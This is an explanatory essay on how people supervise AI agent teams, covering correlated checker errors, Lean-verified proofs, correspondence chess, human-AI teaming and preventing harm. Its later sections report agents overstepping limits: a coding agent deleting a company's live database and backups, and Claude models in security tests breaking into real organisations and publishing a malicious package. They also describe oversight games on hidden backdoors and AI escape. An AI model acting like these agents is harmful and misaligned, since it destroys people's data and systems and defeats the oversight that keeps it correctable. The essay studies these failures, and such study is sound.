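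Whether agents work better as one group or as separate teams can depend on the task. Lattimer and colleagues found this when they arranged the same ten agents both ways on a set of programming tasks called ProgramLab. Choosing the better arrangement gained up to 13 points. Management researchers have found the same with people, and call it contingency theory.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

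A second agent can review the first one's work to catch mistakes, but how well this works depends on whether the two agents miss the same ones.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. For anything in between,

share missed by both = m² + ρ · m · (1 − m),

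where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m at 20% and ρ at 0.5, both miss 12%, three times as many as with unrelated checkers. More checkers don't solve the problem. Ten unrelated checkers would together miss about one error in ten million, but ten identical ones would still miss one in five.

A supervisor can estimate how often two checkers miss the same errors by planting known errors in the work they review. If each checker misses 10 of 50 planted errors and their misses are unrelated, about two errors (4%) should get past both. If six get past both, the shared miss rate is 12%.

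Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

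These percentages measure which wrong answer the models chose, not how often both were wrong, so they can't be used directly in the formula above. They do show that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks. A supervisor who accepts an answer because two agents reached it separately will sometimes accept a mistake they share.

Picking a checker from another company helped only slightly. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2–7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. So the two best agents available, the pair a supervisor would most like to use, may be among the least independent.

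Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models.

Having models vote doesn't get around this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. If each model had been right 80% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. But models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, usually an attractive one.

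In the shop, the same model might write the tax fix, the tests and the review. If it misses refunds when fixing the tax, it may also miss them when writing the tests or reviewing the changes. The developer would then see a finished fix, passing tests and an approving review, even though none of them accounted for refunds. A fresh reviewer like Groth's helps because it hasn't followed the first agent's reasoning, but it still has any blind spots from its training.

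Lattimer and colleagues also mention that models tend to agree with what they're told, even when it is wrong. The developer could therefore give the reviewer the original request and the code, but not the bug agent's explanation of why the fix is complete. A check that works differently, such as the test that compares refunds with payments, is better still because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing where the tax code is.

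### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Mathematics offers the best example of such a check. Lean is a programming language in which people or agents can write a proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Lean's kernel, the part that does the verifying, applies fixed logical rules, so it rejects an invalid proof no matter how many agents found it convincing.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that other mathematicians needed months to check. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take a person about 450 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

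The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can look up which statements are ready to prove. Each statement and each proof also has its own file, so many agents can work without editing the same one. Peng's only mathematical guidance was occasional remarks about priorities, such as that one theorem should be finished soon.

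Agents have since needed even less direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The agents used ordinary tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me, and finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. Their proof was a seventh as long as the one from the first run.

Mollick (2026) had expected that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they build companies, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* he now thinks that organizing work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". The second Fermat run supports this view, but the agents started with a good deal of help. Martin and colleagues gave them 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the first run. People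 or earlier agents had already done much of the work of dividing up the problem.

The classification of finite simple groups was a larger project. Groups describe symmetry, and all other finite groups can be built from the finite simple groups. The original proof that mathematicians had found them all ran to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines. About 30 people contributed, so one person didn't oversee this project alone.

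Axiom's agents also found mistakes in the published work. Most were minor, but 34 needed a real repair. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one important step and had to prove that step another way. Experts had missed some of the mistakes for decades.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, goes beyond the limit of "fewer than ten" and argues for outlawing large swarms because nobody can keep track of what all the agents are doing. Nobody kept track of everything in the Fermat project either, and the proof is still correct. This only partly answers Davenport's concern, because Lean checks the finished proof, not what agents do to a computer while writing it. In the second run, Martin and colleagues therefore cut the agents off from the internet and had a separate program check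 every command.

### What a person still had to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Notes from a course at MIT (2026) call this gap "specification risk" and leave it to the human to check.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It allows a, b and c to be any natural number, which in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

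A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If an agent accidentally stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for n = 4, a case that Fermat proved, Lean would correctly accept a proof of that statement. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed the check could believe that the agents had proved the whole theorem.

A person can guard against this by writing the statement themselves. The Lean manual recommends putting it in a file that the agents can't edit. A tool called comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. For Fermat's theorem, comparator confirmed that the proved statement matched the one in Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that experts have checked. A person could therefore read a statement of a line or two and let the computer check the 13 million lines.

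The statement of the classification is much harder to read, because it has to define every group on the list. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, in a library that AI wrote. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no family. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that these definitions are right. If one described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition that covered too many groups could make the theorem easier to prove without anyone noticing.

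A Lean file may also prove less than its readers assume. Buzzard looked at 290 results from an OpenAI model, all with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that these files covered the main theorems, but a supervisor who looked only for the words "checked in Lean" would miss this.

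Someone also has to run the file and check it for gaps and added assumptions. Running the first Fermat proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, after Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Lean lets an author leave a gap with the word "sorry" or add new assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no such gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A small risk remains even after these checks, because Lean itself has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through.

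The online shop has no equivalent of Fermat's theorem, a short statement that everyone agreed on centuries before the work began. The developer could have agents prove that a full refund always equals the payment, but would first have to think of refunds. No proof would settle whether customers should be able to combine discount codes.

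## Does a human manager still improve results as agents grow more capable?

In the second Fermat run, people contributed mostly by settling what the agents were to prove.

A supervisor can improve an agent team's results by doing part of the task, choosing which answers to accept, or setting the requirements. In the online shop, the developer might repair the refund code by hand, reject the bug agent's fix, or decide whether customers may combine discount codes. Agents may become better than people at some of these long before they do at others.

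Chess offers the longest record of people working with programs that play far better than they do. It is a test of whether people can still find good moves or choose well among an engine's suggestions, but not of how well they decide what the goal should be, because the rules already define a win.

### World championships with hardly any wins

The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments ended in 2008, but people still play with engine help in correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits any engine, and its standard time control gives each player 50 days for ten moves.

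The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists results for the first 32 world championship finals. The last two rows of the table come from *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) and the following year's report (Tani, 2026). Tani is the ICCF official who runs the title tournaments.

| Final | Years | Games drawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
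| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 80 of 136 | 59% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 112 of 136 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | Every game finished by August 2026 | 100% |

Even the few wins in recent finals are weak evidence of skill. In the 32nd, one of the 17 players lost 13 games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that nearly all this player's games stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions, as if the player had forfeited them. The 120 games among the other 16 players produced only four wins, one of which came from a clerical error in entering a move.

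The American Jon Edwards became champion on a tiebreak after four players finished level. He had won two games, one through the clerical error and the other against the player who finished last.

Every game in the 33rd final was a draw except for ten wins against the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, which followed his sudden death during the event. The ten winners shared the title, and the six players who had drawn with him finished half a point behind.

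By late August 2026, about 57 of the 105 games in the 34th final had finished, and none had produced a win. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

### What a champion thinks the player adds

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) doesn't think the computers won the title by themselves. He argues that engines calculate superbly but are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. He therefore thinks the player should choose openings that lead to such positions, study how grandmasters have handled them, and then use the engine to test plans rather than to find them.

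A 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, shows how this can work. On move 12, Edwards moved a bishop to a square that engines had rejected because the move seemed to lose a knight. An engine left running on the position kept that evaluation for days. But when Edwards restarted it from the position four moves later, after White had sacrificed the bishop, it found that White was winning. Edwards knew where to look because he had written a book about this kind of sacrifice.

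The engine did nearly all the calculation in that example, but Edwards decided to spend computing time on a line it had dismissed. Cramton and Stephen did something similar in 2005 when they played a line forward and searched again from there.

Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, described much the same work to Nastasio (2018) in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. Morrow sorted possible moves by type, such as all the pawn moves or all the knight moves, and made the engine examine some that neither Morrow nor the engine had considered. Morrow thought a player who simply copied a strong engine could reach a fairly good rating but not the top.

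These contributions are hard to separate from the effect of hardware. Edwards ran two servers that together could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and attributes the win over Lobanov partly to Russian players' lack of powerful computers. But Morrow was ranked ninth in the United States while using a computer from 2008.

Both players also expected the human advantage to shrink. Morrow predicted in 2018 that correspondence players would soon be able to prepare a set of safe openings and never lose. Later in 2023, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards placed the win over Lobanov in an earlier period, before neural-network engines took over. He now thought that slow maneuvering with locked pawns might be the "remaining main human hope".

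Edwards tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to make Osipov advance one pawn step by step until it reached a square where it would leave Black's position open to attack. Forcing the pawn to its fourth rank took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the next step too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

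Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) takes the opposite view. According to the post, people in centaur teams mainly decided which engine to trust when engines disagreed, which stopped making sense once engines became so strong. Engines have since become more varied, so choosing between them is worthwhile again, but a program now makes the choice.

### Why draws can't settle it

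In a correspondence chess final, every player is a person using an engine. If each person adds 50 rating points to their engine's strength, the players are as evenly matched as if each added nothing. The results therefore show only how much the players differ from one another, not how much each person adds to their engine.

Draws also make improvement hard to see. Good play by both sides seems to lead to a draw, so a player who already avoids every losing mistake gains nothing by playing better. One would therefore expect a high draw rate whether people added nothing or added something that no longer affected the score.

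To find out whether humans still improve on chess engines' results, organizers would have to match strong players using engines against the same engines playing alone, with equal hardware and time. Nickel's 2014 tournament came close to this, and the human-engine teams led by about 30 rating points, but today's engines are much stronger.

Such a match would need many games if they started from the normal position. Suppose 2% of games had a winner, and the person's team won three out of four of those. Telling this apart from luck would take about 30 games with a winner, or about 1,500 games in all. Even a match that long would have roughly a one in five chance of missing the advantage.

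Organizers could get more decisive games by starting from positions that favor one side, as the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between engines, already does. The team and the engine would play each opening twice, swapping sides, so that the opening favored neither. Organizers would then measure how often the team outscored the engine over the two games.

A second engine-only entry could have twice the computing power. If it gained as many points over the ordinary engine as the person did, an expert's months of work would improve results about as much as doubling the computing power.

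The ICCF is trying unbalanced openings for a different reason. According to *ICCF: Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025), a trial tournament uses openings from TCEC to make games more engaging and diverse. Nickel helped organize another experiment, in which a draw can earn the player with more material 3 points and the opponent 1, instead of 2 each. Both formats could separate strong correspondence players from weaker ones, but in both, people using engines still play against other people using engines.

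### When a team does worse than its better member

Researchers outside chess have often tested people, AI and the two together on the same task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI team with whichever member did better alone.

| | Team compared with its better member, in standard deviations |
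|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Tasks where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 |
| Tasks where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text | +0.19 |

On average, teams did somewhat worse than their better member. An effect of −0.23 would put the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better member's results. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance.

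Two of the experiments show the pattern. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves or the AI. People who are worse at it overrule good answers and accept bad ones. Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated chess teams had a similar problem. Neither practical manager achieved synergy once one player was much stronger than the other.

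In these experiments, people working with AI still beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. Someone who compares their work before and after they had AI will therefore see a clear improvement, even if the AI would have done better without them.

If the pattern still holds, human decisions will reduce the quality of more and more work as AI overtakes people at more tasks. But the analysis compares different tasks at one time rather than following the same task as the AI improves. It also covers systems from before mid-2023, most of which made a single recommendation, whereas a supervisor can question an agent, give it missing information or send it back to work.

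Later tests have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a second trial by many of the same researchers, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about what GPT-4 scored alone.

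Riedl and Weidmann's estimates are more encouraging. They imply that people working with GPT-4o answered nearly 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, perhaps because people could reply to the model.

### Doctors who are usually wrong when they disagree

By 2026 the gap between AI and physicians had grown. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reports a study in which its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

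Those scores show how hard it would be for a physician to improve on the system's results, though they don't measure how the two would do together. If their mistakes were unrelated, only the system would be right on 53% of the hard cases, and only the physician on 6%. When just one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten.

Someone who always knew whether to believe the physician or the AI would be right in 89% of cases, so physicians could still improve the results. But they would have to recognize the few disagreements in which they were right. If they trusted themselves every time, the team would be right only 36% of the time.

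Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's work. Whether an elderly patient should have a risky operation depends on what the patient wants from the years ahead, as well as on the diagnosis. The simulated cases measured whether the diagnosis was right.

### Solving research problems and choosing them

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is a closer comparison to supervising agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe agents at Anthropic that worked as researchers to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

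Here the agents did the task better than people, in a field where people had been the experts. But each failure came with a measurement, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again, much as agents proving a theorem can check their attempts with Lean. The measurements also left humans little to do in choosing among the agents' methods. It still mattered that the ten failures were worth fixing and that the measurements captured them.

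Judging proposals before anyone has tried them is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Newer models didn't close this gap. In Sarah Wang's rerun (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, November 2026), two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

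With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction, so a score of 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing, and the November scores don't show that models got worse. They do suggest that progress in solving research problems hadn't carried over to this kind of judgment.

Still, the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. A model that chose an unfashionable proposal would lose points even if the proposal later worked. Human experts also agree with each other more easily because they share training and opinions. A better test would be to carry out both proposals in some pairs and compare the results, though that would take far more time and money.

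When agents can measure their own success, a human supervisor may soon have little to add between setting the goal and receiving the result. An expert supervisor can probably still help a good deal when the agents have to choose between untested directions.

### When does rejecting an answer help?

The supervisor's ability to do the task and ability to choose among answers can come apart. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose an agent is right on a share p of its tasks. The supervisor rejects a share d of the wrong answers and, by mistake, a share f of the right ones. Whatever replaces a rejected answer is right with probability r. The supervisor then changes the share of correct results by

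gain = (1 − p) · d · r − p · f · (1 − r).

The first part counts wrong answers that become right, and the second counts right answers that become wrong. Suppose the supervisor rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. The supervisor can then either replace each rejected answer with their own, which is right 70% of the time, or have the agent try again with its usual chance of success.

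| Agent's success rate | Gain when the supervisor does the work | Gain when the agent tries again |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +12.2 points | +9.6 points |
| 90% | +0.8 points | +3.6 points |
| 99% | −2.6 points | +0.4 points |

The supervisor does best by taking over from the weakest agent, but taking over from the strongest makes the results worse, even though the supervisor is just as good at spotting mistakes. Sending the strongest agent's work back still helps a little, because the supervisor rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. A person can therefore still improve results by reviewing an agent's work when taking over no longer helps.

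But with more capable agents, the gain requires a lot of repeated work. When the agent succeeds 99% of the time, the supervisor sends back about one answer in ten, and nearly all of those were right. Whether a gain of 0.4 points justifies that much repeated work depends on how serious a mistake would be.

The table also assumes that the supervisor keeps catching half of the mistakes. As agents improve, they may make fewer obvious mistakes first, leaving the silent ones that people often miss. If the supervisor comes to reject only one in ten wrong answers, the same rate as for right answers, asking the agent to try again won't improve the results. An agent may also repeat its mistake on the second attempt, which would reduce any gain.

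### Will people always be needed to decide what they want?

The best argument that human managers will keep improving results is that what counts as a good result often depends on what the manager wants. A rule about discount codes is right for the shop partly because its owner prefers it, just as a patient's preference helps determine which treatment is right. Even a more capable agent can't replace the owner as the source of those preferences. The owner also knows things nobody has written down, such as which customers they promised to treat generously.

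This contribution could even become more valuable as agents improve. If an agent team can build a feature in ten minutes instead of a week, the shop can change its checkout many times a month, and each change raises questions about what the owner wants. Groth's one-person company already works somewhat like this. With agents building so quickly, a bad choice would waste more work than it used to.

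A good counterargument is that an agent doesn't need to have the owner's preferences if it can predict them. It could read years of the owner's decisions and emails, ask a few well-chosen questions, and propose the rule the owner would favor after thinking it over. The owner may answer in a hurry or misjudge what customers will do. Users in the *SWE-chat* sessions sometimes made vague requests or changed their goals partway through, so people don't always start with a clear preference for an agent to distort.

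If agents become good enough at making these decisions, people could keep making them without improving the results. The owner might keep the final say because it is their money and they have to live with the outcome. That is a strong reason to let people decide, but it doesn't show that their decisions improve the product.

The history of chess supports the sceptics to some extent. People first contributed moves, then choices between engines, then long-term plans, and each mattered less as engines improved. But the aim of chess is fixed, whereas a shop owner can change their mind about what the shop is for, and no amount of past sales fully determines what they will choose next.

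For now, the evidence differs depending on what the human manager contributes. People have lost their advantage in many tasks where success is easy to measure. Their judgment about which answers or proposals to accept still improves results in some fields and worsens them in others, depending largely on whether they know more than the AI. I expect this benefit to fade next, because agents can learn from the outcomes of past choices. There is little direct evidence on whether people help by choosing the goal, since most experiments set it in advance.

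### Which observations would tell?

A company could test the value of its supervisors by giving the same agents the same tasks under three conditions. A supervisor would choose which results to accept in the first, an agent would choose in the second, and results would go through without any selection in the third. The company would then judge all the results by refunds, customer complaints and other outcomes over the following months, without knowing who had chosen each result.

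One such comparison would soon be out of date, so the company would have to repeat it with each new generation of agents. If supervisors kept the same advantage over several generations, the case that humans add lasting value would be much stronger. If the advantage shrank each time, that would suggest agents were overtaking the supervisors' judgment, as computers overtook human skill at chess.

Decisions about goals need a different test. Before the owner answers a question such as whether customers can combine discount codes, an agent would record the answer it predicts and the rule it would recommend. Some months later, the owner would compare both rules and their likely effects without being told which rule came from the agent. If owners usually preferred their own rules, they would still be adding something the agent couldn't supply, but if they usually preferred the agent's, asking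 them would have made the result worse.

Ordinary usage data could also help answer this. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, novices reached verified success about half as often as users who knew more about the task. If that gap disappeared on equally hard tasks as models improved, knowledge of the subject would no longer improve results much. If it stayed the same or grew, better agents would be making expert supervisors more productive without replacing their expertise.

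## Can a supervisor prevent harm from agents that work faster or know more?

A supervisor who can no longer improve an agent's work may still be able to stop the agent from doing damage, for example by keeping the test agent out of the online shop's live database. Preventing harm leaves less room for error, however. A supervisor can let through one bad feature in ten and still do well, but letting through a single deletion of the orders table is enough to lose the orders.

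To prevent harm, the supervisor has to notice the dangerous action in time, understand what it will do, have the power to stop it, and be willing to use that power. If each condition independently holds 90% of the time, all four hold only 66% of the time. Fast agents leave less time to notice, and agents that know more than the supervisor are harder to understand.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, set a coding agent to work on a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of a system. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Notebookcheck reports that it ran into a credential mismatch and, instead of stopping to ask, deleted the company's live database and every backup with a single command. This took about nine seconds, according to Crane's online account, reported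 in Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026). The outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Nobody could have noticed in time by watching. At an average speed, a person reads about 36 words in nine seconds, and Crane would already have had to be looking at the screen.

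A compulsory approval request would have removed the time pressure, because the agent would have had to wait. Crane would still have had to understand the request, and deleting some storage can look routine during work on a practice copy. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, with broad permissions. Crane would have needed to know that the token also gave access to the live system and that the backups would be deleted along with the data.

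A supervisor can't use a stop button to prevent harm from a single command that takes effect at once. Crane could protect the company's database only by arranging safeguards beforehand, such as a key that opened only the practice copy or a backup the agent couldn't reach. Lack of motivation was unlikely to be the problem, since a founder has strong reason to protect that database.

The agent had safety rules and afterward admitted breaking all of them. The admission shows that written rules weren't enough, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Passi and Singh warn that models' explanations of their own actions are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

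### Months before anyone noticed

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which speed was not the problem. Each began as a test of whether a Claude model could break into a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and the models broke into real organizations' systems. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

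These runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no messages from a person. A supervisor would have had plenty of time to step in, but nobody was watching. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally only had software review a sample of the records afterward. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The earliest of the first three cases dated from April. Anthropic didn't find the fourth, from January, until August because its July search had missed a set of records. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

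Checking a sample of runs is a poor way to find incidents this rare. The first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July. A random tenth of those runs would have had a 47% chance of including any of the six. Reading every run, at ten minutes each, would take one person nearly 12 years of full-time work.

Even people who had the records misunderstood them. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and were reckless in pursuing the task. The company says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Specialists at the company that built the model made this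 mistake, so a developer skimming three traces can make it too.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day it noticed the problem. That decision was easier because the company already had evidence. A supervisor who stops a run on only a suspicion has to give up work that is probably fine.

Supervisors can't count on the agent to stop itself. One research model called off its attack when it realized the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns started from points in the same record. The model in the January incident broke into other systems after it found no way to abandon its task. It might have done less harm if it could have handed the task back to a person.

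This is the company's own account. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, with access to the records and employees.

### Where a harmless request goes wrong

Crane's request was harmless, and so were most of the instructions that Anthropic's models received, apart from the fictional attack. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent at PocketOS apparently went wrong while planning, when it decided it could fix a credential problem by deleting storage. It then carried out that plan without a technical error.

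Passi and Singh studied this gap in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Besides the agent that used one fly's speed for the whole group, they describe a task in which an agent must label whether a walking fly's leg is on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher can check the labels quickly with a chart of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something went wrong earlier.

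The same researcher described a mistake that the chart can't reveal. The programming language Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program still runs without errors and the legs still alternate.

The laboratory could reduce such mistakes by specifying more of the method, but then the agent's success would be weaker evidence of what it can do by itself. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones cost more because the agent used more tokens.

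The fieldwork gives good examples of how hard it is to understand an agent's work, even for experts with time to study it. It provides less evidence about preventing damage, because the researchers mostly examined finished runs and errors such as mislabeling a fly don't harm anyone.

Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. They want the companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want organizations that use agents to decide in advance who may halt an agent or revoke its access, and to give those people time and training. This is good advice for a hospital or a bank, but a developer working alone can share responsibility only with the company that made the agent.

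### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents are bad for the people who oversee them. As an agent does more of the work, its overseer practices less, pays less attention and approves more quickly. Companies may then treat quick approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train it to get more of them. The agent would learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, and overseers would look even less closely.

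Some parts of this argument have more support than others. People do tire of approving things, but the evidence on loss of skill is mixed, as the two colonoscopy studies showed. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

Their remedies cover all four conditions. To help people notice and understand, an interface could prompt the developer to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption behind an approval. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together. To preserve people's power to stop it, the agent would need explicit approval before consequential actions. To keep people willing, an organization could drop targets for how much work they approve, and make sure that approvers don't benefit from approving an action.

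An organization could also plant known errors in agents' work and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. The planted errors would show whether a reviewer can catch serious harms that rarely occur in ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge performance.

Extra questions also take time. If each answer takes 30 seconds, answering a question about each of 100 daily requests would take the developer 50 minutes, and the answers would soon become as automatic as the approvals. Limiting the question to the five most consequential requests would take two and a half minutes, but something has to identify those five.

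Sceptics reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Sceptics also object that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, two newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high to stop overseeing them.

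### AI help with work beyond the supervisor's ability

Rest and practice won't let a supervisor judge work that is beyond their ability. Scalable oversight means using AI to help judge such work, often by having a trusted weaker model check an untrusted stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight falls as the difference in ability grows.

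In one study, language models played four games that each pitted an overseer against an opponent. The results gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. As in chess, the gap between the two players' ratings determines the overseer's chance of winning, which is 24% when it is rated 200 points below its opponent, 9% at 400 points below, and 1% at 800 points below.

Those ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and finally levels off. The slope of that line can differ between overseers and opponents. The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability.

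| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find harmful behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

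These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate overseers. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, but every check must succeed. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each extra point of ability adds one point of skill. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the overseer wins 9.1% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them lowers the success rate to 5.8%, because two checks must now succeed and each does so only 24% of the time.

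If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability, checking the stronger model directly works 50% of the time. With a chain of two links, each check works 76% of the time and both work 58% of the time, so the extra link helps. This agrees with the paper's result that chains work only when the task favors the overseer.

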